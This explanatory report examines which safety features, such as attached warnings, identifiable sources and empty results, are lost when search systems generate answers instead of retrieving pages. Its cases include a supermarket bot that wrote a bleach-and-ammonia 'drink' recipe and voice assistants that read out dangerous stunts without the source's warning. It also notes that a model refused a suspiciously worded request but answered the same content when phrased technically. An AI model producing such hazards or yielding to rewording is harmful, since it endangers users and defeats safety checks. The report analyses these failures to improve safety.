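# Safety properties lost when moving from retrieval to generation

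## What changes when a system writes an answer instead of finding one?

A web search engine finds documents that people have already written and ranks them. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes new text word by word. People ask both the same questions, and the big search engines now combine the two. The shift from retrieval to generation matters for safety because human-written text often protects readers in ways nobody planned. For instance, a page about a dangerous mixture of chemicals often begins by telling the reader not to make it. A *safety property* is any feature of a system that lowers the chance or severity of harm, whether or not someone designed it to.

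One example is the recipe tool that the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched in June 2023 to help customers use up leftovers. According to the launch announcement, PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), customers could get a recipe by entering three or more ingredients. By August, the political commentator Liam Hehir had entered water, bleach and ammonia, and the bot had written a recipe for an "Aromatic Water Mix". Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom's Famous Mustard Gas* quotes the bot's description of the drink as the "perfect non-alcoholic beverage to quench your thirst and refresh your senses". The New Zealand news outlet Newshub reported the serving suggestion, "Serve chilled and enjoy the refreshing fragrance."

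Foodstuffs, the parent company, told Gizmodo that some people had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". It told Newshub that it had built in safeguards, including rules against items that aren't ingredients, and would keep fine-tuning them. The website's disclaimer said that users had to be over 18, that no human reviewed the recipes, and that the company did not promise that a dish was "suitable for consumption". Neither outlet reported that anyone was hurt, and many people who posted recipes were clearly trying to make the bot fail. PAK'nSAVE retired the bot in March 2025, after about 88,300 recipes.

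The bleach and ammonia in the drink would give off chloramine gases, not chlorine, which comes from mixing bleach with an acid, according to Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* and Ontario Poison Centre's *Bleach*. Both gases injure the lungs. TRT World wrongly reported that the drink would produce chlorine, as did Gizmodo at first.

A web search for the names of the two products returns pages where a reader can hardly reach the chemistry without seeing a warning first. The Washington page opens with "Don't mix bleach with ammonia, acids, or other cleaners", followed by the symptoms, a list of household products that unexpectedly contain ammonia, and advice on whom to call. The State of New Jersey's *Hazard Alert Mixing Cleaners* starts with "Never mix".

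The comparison is not quite even, since Hehir didn't ask about bleach but gave a list of ingredients to a program built to write recipes. Still, before journalists wrote about this recipe, a search for a drink made of water, bleach and ammonia would presumably have found none.

### How search engines, language models and their combination work

Google tells website owners that its search has three stages. Programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Google then analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks the most representative page of each group, and may store the result in a very large database called an index. When a user types a query, the system finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's language and location. A site's owner can block the crawler, and Google may leave a low-quality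 page out of the index.

The classical form of such a database is the inverted index, which works much like the index at the back of a book. For every word, it lists the documents that contain the word and the positions where it appears. Newer systems add an index of vectors, long lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other, so that a query can match a page that shares none of its words. In their proposal *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google (2021) point out that the basic plan of indexing, retrieving and ranking has hardly changed in decades. They also stress that such a system returns references to documents that may contain the answer instead of answering the question itself, so the user still has to look for the answer.

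A language model has no such index. In pre-training, developers have it predict words across an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until the predictions improve. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the parameters further for a particular job, such as answering questions helpfully. What the model has learned about the world through this training is its *stored knowledge*, which research papers usually call parametric knowledge. The model doesn't keep the pages it was trained on as separate documents. Metzler and colleagues thought the main weakness of such models was that they work with sequences of words and lose the link to documents, including each document's author, origin, authority and whether it is for or against something. They called the models of their day dilettantes. That label has dated quickly,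 but a model that answers from stored knowledge alone still has no document in its input that it could cite.

The meal planner fits this description. TRT World reported that it ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Gizmodo wrote that such programs learn which ingredients often go together but nothing about what happens when someone combines them. That explanation is probably too simple, even for programs from 2023. The bot also tended to use every ingredient it was given. When Gizmodo's reporter entered radishes, Oreos and CBD (a cannabis extract), it suggested a salad containing all of them.

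Developers of general chatbots also add safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for years. It trained the model either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the request and the intention the model could infer from it. Gizmodo noted that ChatGPT and the other major chatbots already had restrictions on requests for poisonous gas at the time of the meal planner. Hehir's list did not look like such a request. That may be why the meal planner, which reportedly ran on an OpenAI model, wrote the recipe, although no outside observer knows how Foodstuffs had set it up.

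Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, joins the search engine to the model. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, set it out in a short formula. A user asks a question *q*. A retriever, which is a small search engine, picks the *k* most relevant documents from a collection; call them *D*. The language model *G* then receives one long text, made up of an instruction *i*, the documents and the question, and writes a response *r*:

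r = G(i + D + q)

The plus signs stand for joining pieces of text. The instruction might be to answer the question using only the documents that follow. A model without retrieval works from

r = G(i′ + q)

where the prime marks a different instruction, since there are no documents to mention. In An and colleagues' own experiments *D* was five paragraphs from Wikipedia.

*G* appears on the right-hand side of both formulas, so the model composes every word of the response with or without documents. *D* only gives it more text to work from. The formula does not require *r* to repeat what *D* contains, keep its cautions, or stay within it. Whether the documents make the answers safer therefore has to be determined by experiment, and An and colleagues found that they did not for eight of the eleven models tested.

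Most people who see generated answers in search now get them through RAG. Google tells website owners that AI Overviews (the written summaries above the search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search) retrieve pages through the ordinary ranking systems and then write from them. A model also breaks the question into several related ones and searches for each, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The answer can therefore draw on pages that a search for the user's own words would not have found.

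### From whole pages to stored knowledge

Search engines and bare language models are at opposite ends of a scale. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) divides this scale into five steps by how far an answer departs from its sources: snippets of the sources, answers stitched together from quotations, paraphrases that keep all the information, condensed answers that add nothing, and answers that add claims of their own. For questions of safety, a coarser division into four points is enough, with whole pages at one end.

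| Point on the scale | What the user gets | Who composed the words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pages | Links to complete documents | The authors of the pages | Ordinary web search |
| Extracted passages | A piece of one page, presented as the answer | The author of the page, though software decided where to cut | Featured snippets, voice assistants |
| Answers written from documents | New text, usually with links | A language model with documents in view | AI Overviews, chatbots that search |
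| Answers written from stored knowledge | New text | A language model with nothing in view | A chatbot with search switched off |

The meal planner belongs in the last row, as far as the reports show.

Worledge and colleagues had 31 paid annotators judge answers to 480 questions at each step of their scale, including questions from people seeking medical advice. The freer the writing, the more useful the annotators found it, and the harder it was to check. Even paraphrasing a quotation raised the time needed to verify a sentence by more than 40%. When GPT-4 wrote from stored knowledge and a second program looked for supporting sources afterwards, the citations fully supported 43.4% of the sentences, and checking a sentence took about three times as long as with quotations. These figures are for 2024 systems, and today's may well do better. The trade-off between usefulness and ease of checking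 seems less likely to go away, since readers have to compare a rewritten sentence with the source's wording but only have to find a quotation.

In practice, the two lower rows of the table overlap. A model given documents can still draw on its training, sometimes mid-sentence. Nelson Liu, whose audit of four early AI search engines is covered in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), said there was no easy way to tell how much of an answer came from the search results and how much from the model.

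### Six properties of retrieval

The protections that come with retrieval are of several kinds, and a system can lose one of them while keeping the rest.

The *attached warning*, the property that the bleach pages show best, is a caution in the same document as the hazardous information, so whoever finds one is likely to see the other. It exists only if authors choose to write it, which they do for reasons ranging from liability to decency. The search engine contributes only by delivering the page in one piece.

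An *empty result* is a search that finds no page on the exact question. From it, the user can infer that perhaps nobody has tried the thing or thought it a good idea. Tucker (2020), in *Getting to great matches in Google Search*, announced an explicit message for searches where Google had found nothing that matched particularly well. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, measured how often such notices appear. They ran 1.4 million queries three times between October 2023 and September 2024, and about 1% brought up a banner. Nearly all of these banners were about poor matches, and long queries were the most likely to get one. A separate banner for unreliable results appeared for only 301 queries in the first round and for none in the last, though the quality of the results had barely changed. The queries came from social media posts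 that urged people to look something up, so the rates for everyday searching may differ.

The explicit notice is rare. Far more often, users probably have to notice for themselves that the ten links are all about something else. Golebiewski coined the term *data void* for queries that turn up little or nothing, and *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, shows how manipulators fill these gaps with their own material. Though such gaps can be exploited, an empty page still gives the user some warning. The meal planner gave no warning when it produced the recipe it was asked for.

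An *identifiable source* lets the reader see who is making a claim. In the confusion over the gas, for example, a reader who finds "chlorine" in a news story and "chloramine" on a poison centre's page has good reason to believe the poison centre. The reader would lose that reason if a chatbot gave both claims in the same even prose.

Readers can make such a comparison because they have a *choice between several documents*. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems. Ordinary Google search returned nine or ten links nearly every time, while GPT-4o-mini with a search tool cited a median of three sources. Google wrote an AI Overview for 57.8% of the queries, with seven references on average, but few people follow them up. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked on a source inside the summary in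 1% of visits. Hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were also 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers when it could search than when it could not, and rarer still in Google's AI Overviews. This comparison covers only generated text, so it doesn't show how much the web pages themselves hedged.

Orchard and Lodoen (2026), in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, compare two ways of looking for headache remedies. A search yields pages of possible sources, while a chatbot opens with something like "Here are some effective ways" and the user continues by asking more questions. Orchard and Lodoen think that sifting through sources trains people to judge them, and that the chatbot reduces or removes this practice. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

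Gizmodo's article is also an example of an *item that can be corrected or removed*. On 11 August 2023 its editors changed the name of the gas in the text, and everyone who has opened the page since has seen the corrected version. The correction did not reach the headline, which still refers to mustard gas, a different substance, or the copy at Gizmodo Australia, which still refers to chlorine. Still, the article has a page and someone responsible for it. Foodstuffs had no comparable page to fix, because the recipe did not exist until Hehir typed in his list, and taking down one saved copy would not have stopped the bot from writing another. The company could adjust its filters or switch the tool off, and it eventually did both.

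The last property lost is the *limit to what someone has written*. A search engine can return a bad page only if someone has written it. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) treats systems that write answers as a fourth generation of web search, and notes that they could produce information that isn't in any of the retrieved sources, which would make the model a new source. The paper counts this as a promising feature, and for most questions it is one. Someone with an odd set of leftovers and no matching cookbook is better off with a generator. But the generator can also suggest combinations that nobody has written up because they are a bad idea.

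### What generation can add

A system that writes its own text can also do things that a list of links cannot, most obviously *refuse*. A model may refuse because the request is harmful or because the documents it was given don't contain the answer. The second kind of refusal resembles an empty search result, and it doesn't mean that the model has recognised any danger.

*Tailored caution* is a warning written for a particular question and person. Hehir had wondered whether the meal planner would include one. He told Newshub it wouldn't be hard to build in a check that warns users when ingredients shouldn't be mixed. A program asked for a beverage can base its warning on the fact that the user plans to drink the mixture, which a health department doesn't know about the readers of its page.

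Yuan and colleagues describe a form of training that aims at something close to this, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. In a second stage it receives scores. One grader rates the safety *s* of each answer between 0 and 1, another rates its helpfulness *h* on the same range, and the reward is

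reward = h × s

A plainly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare "I can't help with that" gets little. Explaining a risk or suggesting a safer option counts as help. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's users, a model with this training gave safer answers to requests of unclear purpose than an otherwise identical model trained to refuse. More than half of those prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, so the results apply mainly to people who might mean harm, and much less to someone about to make an innocent mistake with bleach.

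A warning attached to a page appears no matter what the reader typed to find the page. A model has to write a new, tailored warning each time, and the wording of the request can determine whether it does. Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained on refusals. It fully answered one technical request but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms.

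## Why do web pages about dangerous combinations tend to carry warnings?

The warnings on the bleach pages exist because some people had reasons to write them and others had reasons to publish them and rank them highly. *Implicit curation* is the combined effect of selection by authors, editors, moderators, law and ranking. It makes some hazardous text rare and puts cautions around some of the rest. It seems to work well for bleach and ammonia, because nearly everyone who writes about that mixture wants to stop people from making it. Implicit curation works much less well on subjects where some authors want to help their readers do the dangerous thing.

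### Who writes about a hazard, and why

Poison centres and health agencies write about dangerous mixtures because they see the injuries. *Cleaning and Disinfectant Chemical Exposures and Temporal Associations with COVID-19*, which drew on US poison centres' records from early 2020, describes both a mixture and the injury that followed. A woman had heard on the news that she should clean her groceries before eating them, so she soaked her produce in a sink of bleach, vinegar and hot water. She noticed a smell like chlorine and began to cough and wheeze. An ambulance took her to hospital, and she went home after a few hours. The news item apparently included no warning about mixing cleaners.

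*Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention* reports a US survey from May 2020. About a third of the adults who responded had done something risky, such as washing food with bleach or deliberately inhaling or swallowing a cleaning product. The report names the hazardous mixtures in the same sentence as the gases they produce and the severe lung damage those gases can cause. An agency writes about such mixtures only because people get hurt, so it has little reason to leave out the harm.

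Doctors also write up accidents in the hope of preventing similar ones. *Maternal death of a hemophilic patient* (Abedi, Mohaghegh and colleagues, 2020) describes a pregnant woman with a bleeding disorder who died after using bleach and detergents together. It concludes that all women, especially pregnant women, need to learn how to use such products properly.

Manufacturers have reason to warn people, since accidents can damage their reputation and lead to lawsuits. Morgan Eberhard, a scientist at Procter & Gamble, complains in the Daily Herald's *Cleaning experts are begging you to stop trying these online 'hacks'* that many cleaning tips on social media come from people without the scientific background to understand the risks. But manufacturers' own documents can be incomplete. *Hazard Classification of Household Chemical Products in Korea* used makers' safety data sheets to classify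 cleaning and disinfecting products, but had to exclude 34 of the 267 because the sheets did not properly identify the ingredients, which companies had claimed were confidential. That makes it hard for outsiders to warn people about mixing those products.

A warning also has to be read. In *Perceptions, Knowledge, and Practices Concerning Indoor Environmental Pollution*, a survey of parents and future parents, only 28.8% regularly looked at the precautions on the products they used. About 7% regularly mixed several cleaning products, and about 16% did so occasionally. A warning at the top of a web page is probably harder to miss than one on the back of a bottle, since the reader came for the text, but these figures don't show this.

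### What people find worth writing down

A more general cause is what people choose to write about. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the gap between how often something happens and how often text mentions it *reporting bias*. They counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. People were described as late about 15 times as often as they were described as on time. Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that people leave out what they expect the reader to know already and pick subjects that interest others.

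Their figures on transport show how large the distortion can be. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Dividing mentions by crashes gives about 7,300 mentions per plane crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 0.4 per car crash. The text wasn't limited to American crashes in 2006, so these ratios are useful only for comparison with each other.

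Newspapers still have the same bias. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their share of media coverage. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) reports from this comparison that heart disease caused 29% of deaths but received 4.1% of the *New York Times*'s coverage of deaths, while terrorism caused less than 0.001% and received 18%. Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the Annenberg School for Communication, searched 823,406 US news articles from 1999 to 2020 and also found that they amplified sensational risks and neglected chronic ones.

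People are more likely to write about cleaning that filled the kitchen with gas than about cleaning that went normally. For household chemicals, this bias should favour caution, because a story about an injury works as a warning even if its author never adds one. Hazardous mixtures are therefore probably followed by harm more often in text than in life, where many people who mix cleaners are unhurt.

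The bias can also remove warnings. People leave out what their audience already knows, so an expert writing for other experts may skip a precaution that a layperson would need. People also mostly deny or forbid things that someone might otherwise expect. For example, nobody captions a photo of a dog and a cat by saying that it contains no parrots. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a very large public collection of captioned images, contain a real negation about the image. Safety advice is very different from captions, so this is only an analogy, but by the same reasoning, health departments write "never mix" about bleach and ammonia because people do mix them, and nobody writes a warning about a combination that no one has thought of. Warnings would then be scarcest for odd combinations, such as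 the lists of ingredients that people typed into the PAK'nSAVE meal planner.

Researchers disagree about how much of this bias a language model picks up. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that the bias makes likely and unlikely events harder for models to tell apart, because text dwells on the unlikely ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that the largest models of the time, such as PaLM and GPT-3, came much closer than smaller ones to human judgments of the typical colours of objects. Kamath and colleagues tested models that combine images and text, and found that bigger models and more data did not bring skills such as counting and handling negation. Captions that annotators wrote on request, including the information that is usually missing, did help. None of these experiments tested whether a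 model can supply a warning that its sources omit as obvious.

### Editors, platforms and the law

Warnings also come from editors, who read a newspaper's or poison centre's text before it is published. Legal liability probably matters less for publishers than for manufacturers. An American manufacturer can be sued for failing to warn about a known danger, but in 1991 a US appeals court ruled in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check its accuracy. Two readers had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. Careful publishers are therefore often more concerned with their reputation than with the law. Even careful editing doesn't keep out all hazardous information, and Wikipedia contains the answers to some dangerous questions.

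Moderators on large platforms usually act after publication. They can take a post down or leave it up with a notice, as TikTok did with many videos about COVID-19. Search engines can drop a page from their index. Any of these steps can come late. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a tool for searching the training data of the language model Apertus, mentions a book with detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. The book was freely available online and only recently disappeared from search indexes, and excerpts from it have probably ended up in training data. Removing a page from an index protects people who search later, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

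Short cleaning videos show what happens when most of these layers are weak. In the TikTok trend called "product overload", people pour many brightly coloured cleaning products into a sink, bathtub or toilet because it looks good on camera. The Daily Herald warns that this can produce deadly chloramine gas. CMM's *Popular TikTok Cleaning Trend May Be Deadly* (2022) put the trend at more than 700 million views. In another trend, people move laundry packets from their child-resistant tubs into clear jars. Boston 25 News reports that the American Cleaning Institute, an industry body, found more than 800,000 posts mentioning or showing this over four years.

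Presumably hardly any of the people who post these videos want to hurt anyone. They aren't thinking about the hazard, and a video that ends without an injury makes the practice look safe. Reporting bias works in both directions, since people make the videos because they are striking, and journalists write about the trend because it is dangerous. Someone who searches for the trend by name will probably find the journalists' warnings, while someone scrolling through TikTok is more likely to see only the video.

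### How ranking favours trusted sources

A search engine can partly make up for careless authors by ranking pages from careful ones higher. Google pays about 16,000 people to judge its results, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), and publishes its instructions to them.

The September 2025 edition of Google's *General Guidelines* sets the strictest standards for topics it calls "Your Money or Your Life", which could seriously affect people's health, safety or finances, or the welfare of society. Raters have to ask whether a careful person would go to experts to prevent harm, and whether even a small inaccuracy could hurt someone. When to go to the emergency room is clearly such a topic, how often to replace a toothbrush might be one, and how often to wash jeans is not.

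On these topics, Google distinguishes experience from expertise. For example, it values forums where people describe how they are coping with liver cancer treatment, but wants information about treatment options to come from experts. For cleaning products, this would favour a poison centre's advice over an enthusiast's tips.

Under the instructions, raters must also give the lowest possible score to a page that encourages unsafe behaviour or "substantially downplays the risks of dangerous activities". Google's example is consuming household cleaning products. A page that shows a dangerous activity but discourages imitation, for instance by explaining the risks clearly, does not count as harmful. Raters should treat a page as harmful if it could reasonably be expected to harm the most vulnerable people who see it, even if most readers would be fine.

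Google uses these scores to measure how well its search works and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results for improving it, but they don't move any page up or down. Asked about these topics in May 2026, Google's John Mueller said the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", the trade site Search Engine Roundtable reported. Google's documentation does say that its ranking systems "give even more weight" to signs of expertise and trustworthiness on health and safety topics, according to another article on the site, but outsiders can't measure how much more. A health department's page may also rank well because of who published it, in which case searchers see its warning only as a by-product.

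Ranking affects only what people see when they search. Google's users will almost never see a bad page that it puts on the thirtieth page of results, but a program that collects text for training a language model can download that page as easily as any other. To find out how cautious the collected text is, one has to look at the pages themselves.

### A test on three million pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft sorted web pages into three classes. *Topical* pages report on a harmful subject, explain it or give advice about it, while *toxic* pages promote the harm or instruct people in it. All other pages are *safe*. For instance, a clinical guideline on eating disorders is topical, and a community that promotes anorexia is toxic. This distinction is close to the one Google draws for its raters. Mendu and colleagues applied it to five subjects: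 hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm.

They began with a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out about 50,000 that were even remotely connected with the five subjects. They then assembled a set of 491 pages from these candidates and some unrelated pages. Two experts labelled the set independently, then discussed their disagreements. The experts agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance).

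Mendu and colleagues then wrote detailed labelling instructions for GPT-4o and revised them until its labels matched the experts' well. They had it label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl and from two collections that developers use for training, C4 and FineWeb. Both collections consist of web pages filtered for quality and offensive keywords.

Over all subjects, the experts agreed with 87% of the model's toxic labels (its *precision*), and the model found 79% of the pages the experts considered toxic (its *recall*). Both figures were 77% for illegal activities, but the test included only 21 toxic pages on that subject. For self-inflicted harm, the test included only 12 toxic pages. The model found 10 of them (83% recall) and wrongly labelled about 7 other pages toxic (59% precision). It had particular trouble with pages that merely report something hateful or violent.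 Mendu and colleagues seem to have refined their instructions partly on the same labelled pages, so the model may be somewhat less accurate on new pages.

The table gives the percentage of topical pages, then of toxic pages, and in brackets the number of topical pages for each toxic one.

| Subject | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 0.6 and 0.8 (0.8) | 1.2 and 0.7 (1.7) | 2.4 and 0.9 (2.7) |
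| Self-inflicted harm | 0.4 and 0.9 (0.4) | 0.7 and 0.4 (1.8) | 1.3 and 1.6 (0.8) |
| Hate and violence | 1.2 and 0.2 (6) | 2.8 and 0.3 (9) | 3.5 and 0.3 (12) |
| All five subjects | 3.4 and 4.1 (0.8) | 6.8 and 2.1 (3.2) | 10.6 and 3.9 (2.7) |

The ratios are rough because the percentages are small and rounded, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that human-written text about dangerous things is generally cautious. In Common Crawl, the collection closest to the raw web, toxic pages outnumber topical ones on illegal activities, and they outnumber them by about two to one on self-inflicted harm. Only the hate and violence category resembles the bleach pages, with six topical pages for every toxic one. News reports and histories probably account for many of those topical pages.

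The figures for self-inflicted harm are the least reliable. If the test set's error rates held for all three million pages, and every page wrongly labelled toxic were really topical and vice versa, about 1.1% of FineWeb's pages would be toxic and 1.8% topical, reversing the reported order. In Common Crawl, the two shares would be about equal. The true number of toxic pages may be lower still, because toxic pages are much rarer on the web than in the test set, so false positives would make up a larger share of the pages labelled toxic. The same problem affects the figures for illegal activities. But even if topical pages somewhat outnumbered toxic ones, a great many pages would still promote the harm.

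The differences between the three collections are easier to trust because the same model labelled all of them. The ratio for illegal activities more than triples from Common Crawl to FineWeb, mostly because topical pages become more common. Mendu and colleagues found that C4 and FineWeb contain more news, health and legal pages, while Common Crawl has more shopping sites, which the quality filters tend to remove. The share of toxic pages on illegal activities hardly changes, so these filters did little to remove criminal advice, although developers can also deliberately filter training data for safety. FineWeb looks worse than C4 on self-inflicted harm. About 91% of the toxic pages on this subject concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, and an article on extreme dieting may well pass a filter for offensive words and bad writing.

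The balance of the web depends on the subject and on who has filtered it. One plausible reason is that writers have different motives. Few people gain anything from persuading strangers to make toxic gas at home, but people who sell illegal drugs want to attract customers, and people who run pro-anorexia forums want to encourage their members. Implicit curation would then be strongest for accidents and weakest for harm that somebody wants, which would also explain why the bleach pages make implicit curation look better than it is. Mendu and colleagues' data can't confirm this, because none of their five subjects covers household accidents.

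They also gave 10,376 passages from the labelled pages to six small and medium-sized models that had not been trained to be helpful or safe, and had the models continue each passage from a point where harmful text seemed likely. The models produced toxic text about 76% of the time after a toxic opening, compared with about 12% after a safe or topical one. Without further training, a model mostly continues in the style of the text it is given. Public chatbots get much more training, so these percentages don't apply to them.

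### Topical pages without warnings

A topical page need not contain a warning. A news report about a burglary counts as topical even if it gives no advice, and Mendu and colleagues also put ethical hacking tutorials, which teach people to break into systems with permission, in this class. A cleaning tip that overlooks a chemical reaction would presumably count as safe, since its author isn't writing about harm. The ratios therefore measure what authors seem to be trying to do, and are a poor guide to how often warnings accompany hazards. They also cover only English and give every page equal weight, regardless of how many people read it.

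For household chemicals, a direct count of warnings would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one. Achireko and Young (2026), in *Food Safety Information in Produce Washing and Cooking Doneness Videos on TikTok*, examined safety information in 100 instructional videos, 62 about washing produce and 38 about checking whether meat is done. They note that little research exists on safe food handling on TikTok, and their study doesn't cover mixing cleaners.

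*Household disinfection practices by women living in Egypt* is a survey from the 2020 lockdown on where women got their information on disinfecting and whether bleach had harmed anyone in their household. Most relied mainly on social media, and those with a medical background were less likely to trust it. The survey did not examine social media posts, so it can't show how many mentioned the danger of mixing.

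## When does search itself pass on a hazard without its warning?

Search engines and voice assistants have sometimes extracted a dangerous instruction from a web page and omitted the page's warning. In other cases they delivered the whole page, but its author had never written a warning. Retrieval is therefore not safe in itself, because both can happen without a language model inventing anything.

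### Answers cut from careful pages

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. Alexa described the "penny challenge", in which children touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted phone charger, which can electrocute or badly burn them. According to TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt*, the girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, overheard and shouted "No!" She later told the BBC that her daughter was too smart to have tried it.

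Alexa's words came from an article that the Colorado website Our Community Now published in January 2020 to warn parents about the stunt. Arab News compared the two texts and found that the article's headline began "Watch Out, Parents" and that the warning "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" came almost immediately after the sentence Alexa read out. The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* reports the website's later complaint that Alexa had used its description "without proper context of the situation".

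According to TechRadar, Alexa passed most requests of this kind to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The search worked reasonably well and found a responsible article about a challenge. Software then had to choose a passage short enough to read aloud. It chose the description of the challenge, which was closest to what the girl had asked for, and left out the warnings on either side.

Alexa left out the attached warning but did name the website, so the source was still identifiable. But a name is not much use to a child who can't see the page, and it can even mislead. The Jerusalem Post recalls a 2020 video in which Alexa answered a question about the "Elders of Zion" with an antisemitic conspiracy theory and attributed it to palwatch.org. That site belongs to Palestinian Media Watch, an Israeli group that collects such statements to expose them. Anyone who didn't know this would have taken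 the claim for the group's own opinion.

A Google error from 2021 was arguably worse. A hospital's page about seizures listed things that bystanders should not do, and Google's featured snippet, the boxed extract at the top of the results, presented them as things to do. The usual advice, for example in *First Aid for Seizures* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is not to hold the person down or put anything in their mouth. In such lists, the words "do not" often appear only once, above the first item. If software copies the items without that line, every prohibition becomes an instruction, even though the wording of the items is unchanged.

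In August 2022 Google announced two improvements to its snippets. One checks the short answer displayed in large type, such as how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, against other high-quality pages. The other detects questions with a false premise, such as when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, and Google said it had cut snippets for such questions by 40%. Adi Robertson's *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln* reports that Pandu Nayak, a vice-president for search at Google, acknowledged that neither would have helped with the seizure list. He said that preventing that kind of error depends on software that can "appropriately extract enough of the context". The question about seizures had no false premise, and the hospital's page was sound.

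An extract can also mislead when the software cuts it in a reasonable place. Gizmodo's *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches* describes a search for "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" The snippet was the CDC's advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The CDC was writing about tweezers, but someone asking about teeth could easily read it as a yes.

### First-aid answers compared with their sources

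These cases became known because they were shocking, so they don't show how often extraction loses something important. Birkun and Gautam (2023) studied this more systematically in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*. Around New Year 2023 they entered ten queries into Google, each combining "what to do" or "how to help" with bleeding, chest pain, choking, not breathing or seizure. For each query they collected the featured snippet, if there was one, and up to ten answers from "People also ask", a list of related questions with similar extracts.

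This gave them 98 extracts. They discarded 66, mostly for not addressing the original query, and then five duplicates. They checked the remaining 27, and the pages these came from, against lists of instructions from the Red Cross's 2020 first-aid guidelines.

Only 3 of the 27 extracts included an instruction to call the emergency services, whereas 22 of the 27 source pages gave a number to call. The extracts quoted only part of each page, which must have left out the number in about 19 cases. All three extracts that included a number gave 911, the American one, although Birkun and Gautam had set their search region to the United Kingdom.

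The extracts also left out other instructions. On average, a recommended instruction appeared in full in none of the extracts for choking and in 19.5% of those for seizures, the lowest and highest figures for the five emergencies. The source pages were clearly more complete, with averages from 16.7% for chest pain to 47.6% for bleeding, but on average they still omitted more than half of the recommended instructions or gave them incompletely.

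Birkun and Gautam suspect that Google's software quotes the passage that most resembles the question, which would explain why the emergency number was so often left out. Someone who asks how to help with bleeding gets a passage about bleeding, and a line about calling an ambulance may not closely match the question, however important it is.

Birkun and Gautam also found that 18 of the 27 extracts gave advice that contradicted the guidelines or was suitable only for trained helpers, such as home remedies for chest pain or a tourniquet for bleeding. This count depends partly on the choice of guidelines. For example, they object to rolling people onto their side during a seizure, while the CDC recommends turning them gently onto one side to keep the airway clear. Some source pages also contained potentially harmful advice, so extraction was not always the cause.

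The sample is small, and Google has changed its software since then. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent audit, covering 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Featured snippets appeared for about a third of the queries, and only 7% of the snippets contained any medical safeguard. AI-written summaries did little better, at 11%. The 7% figure doesn't show that extraction removed the safeguards, because many questions about babies don't need one and some of the source pages may not have had any.

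Google has also continued to show extracts from web pages since it introduced AI summaries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026) quotes a Google executive who confirmed that the company sometimes shows a snippet when it can't produce a summary. Gizmodo (2026) reported that users again saw short extracts after Google withdrew its AI summaries for two questions about liver tests in January 2026.

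A missing warning would matter less if people always read the full page. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, found that some users adopted whatever position and reasoning a snippet presented on debated topics such as school uniforms. First aid is a very different subject, but someone standing next to a choking person has even less time to open the source.

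### Pages without a warning to lose

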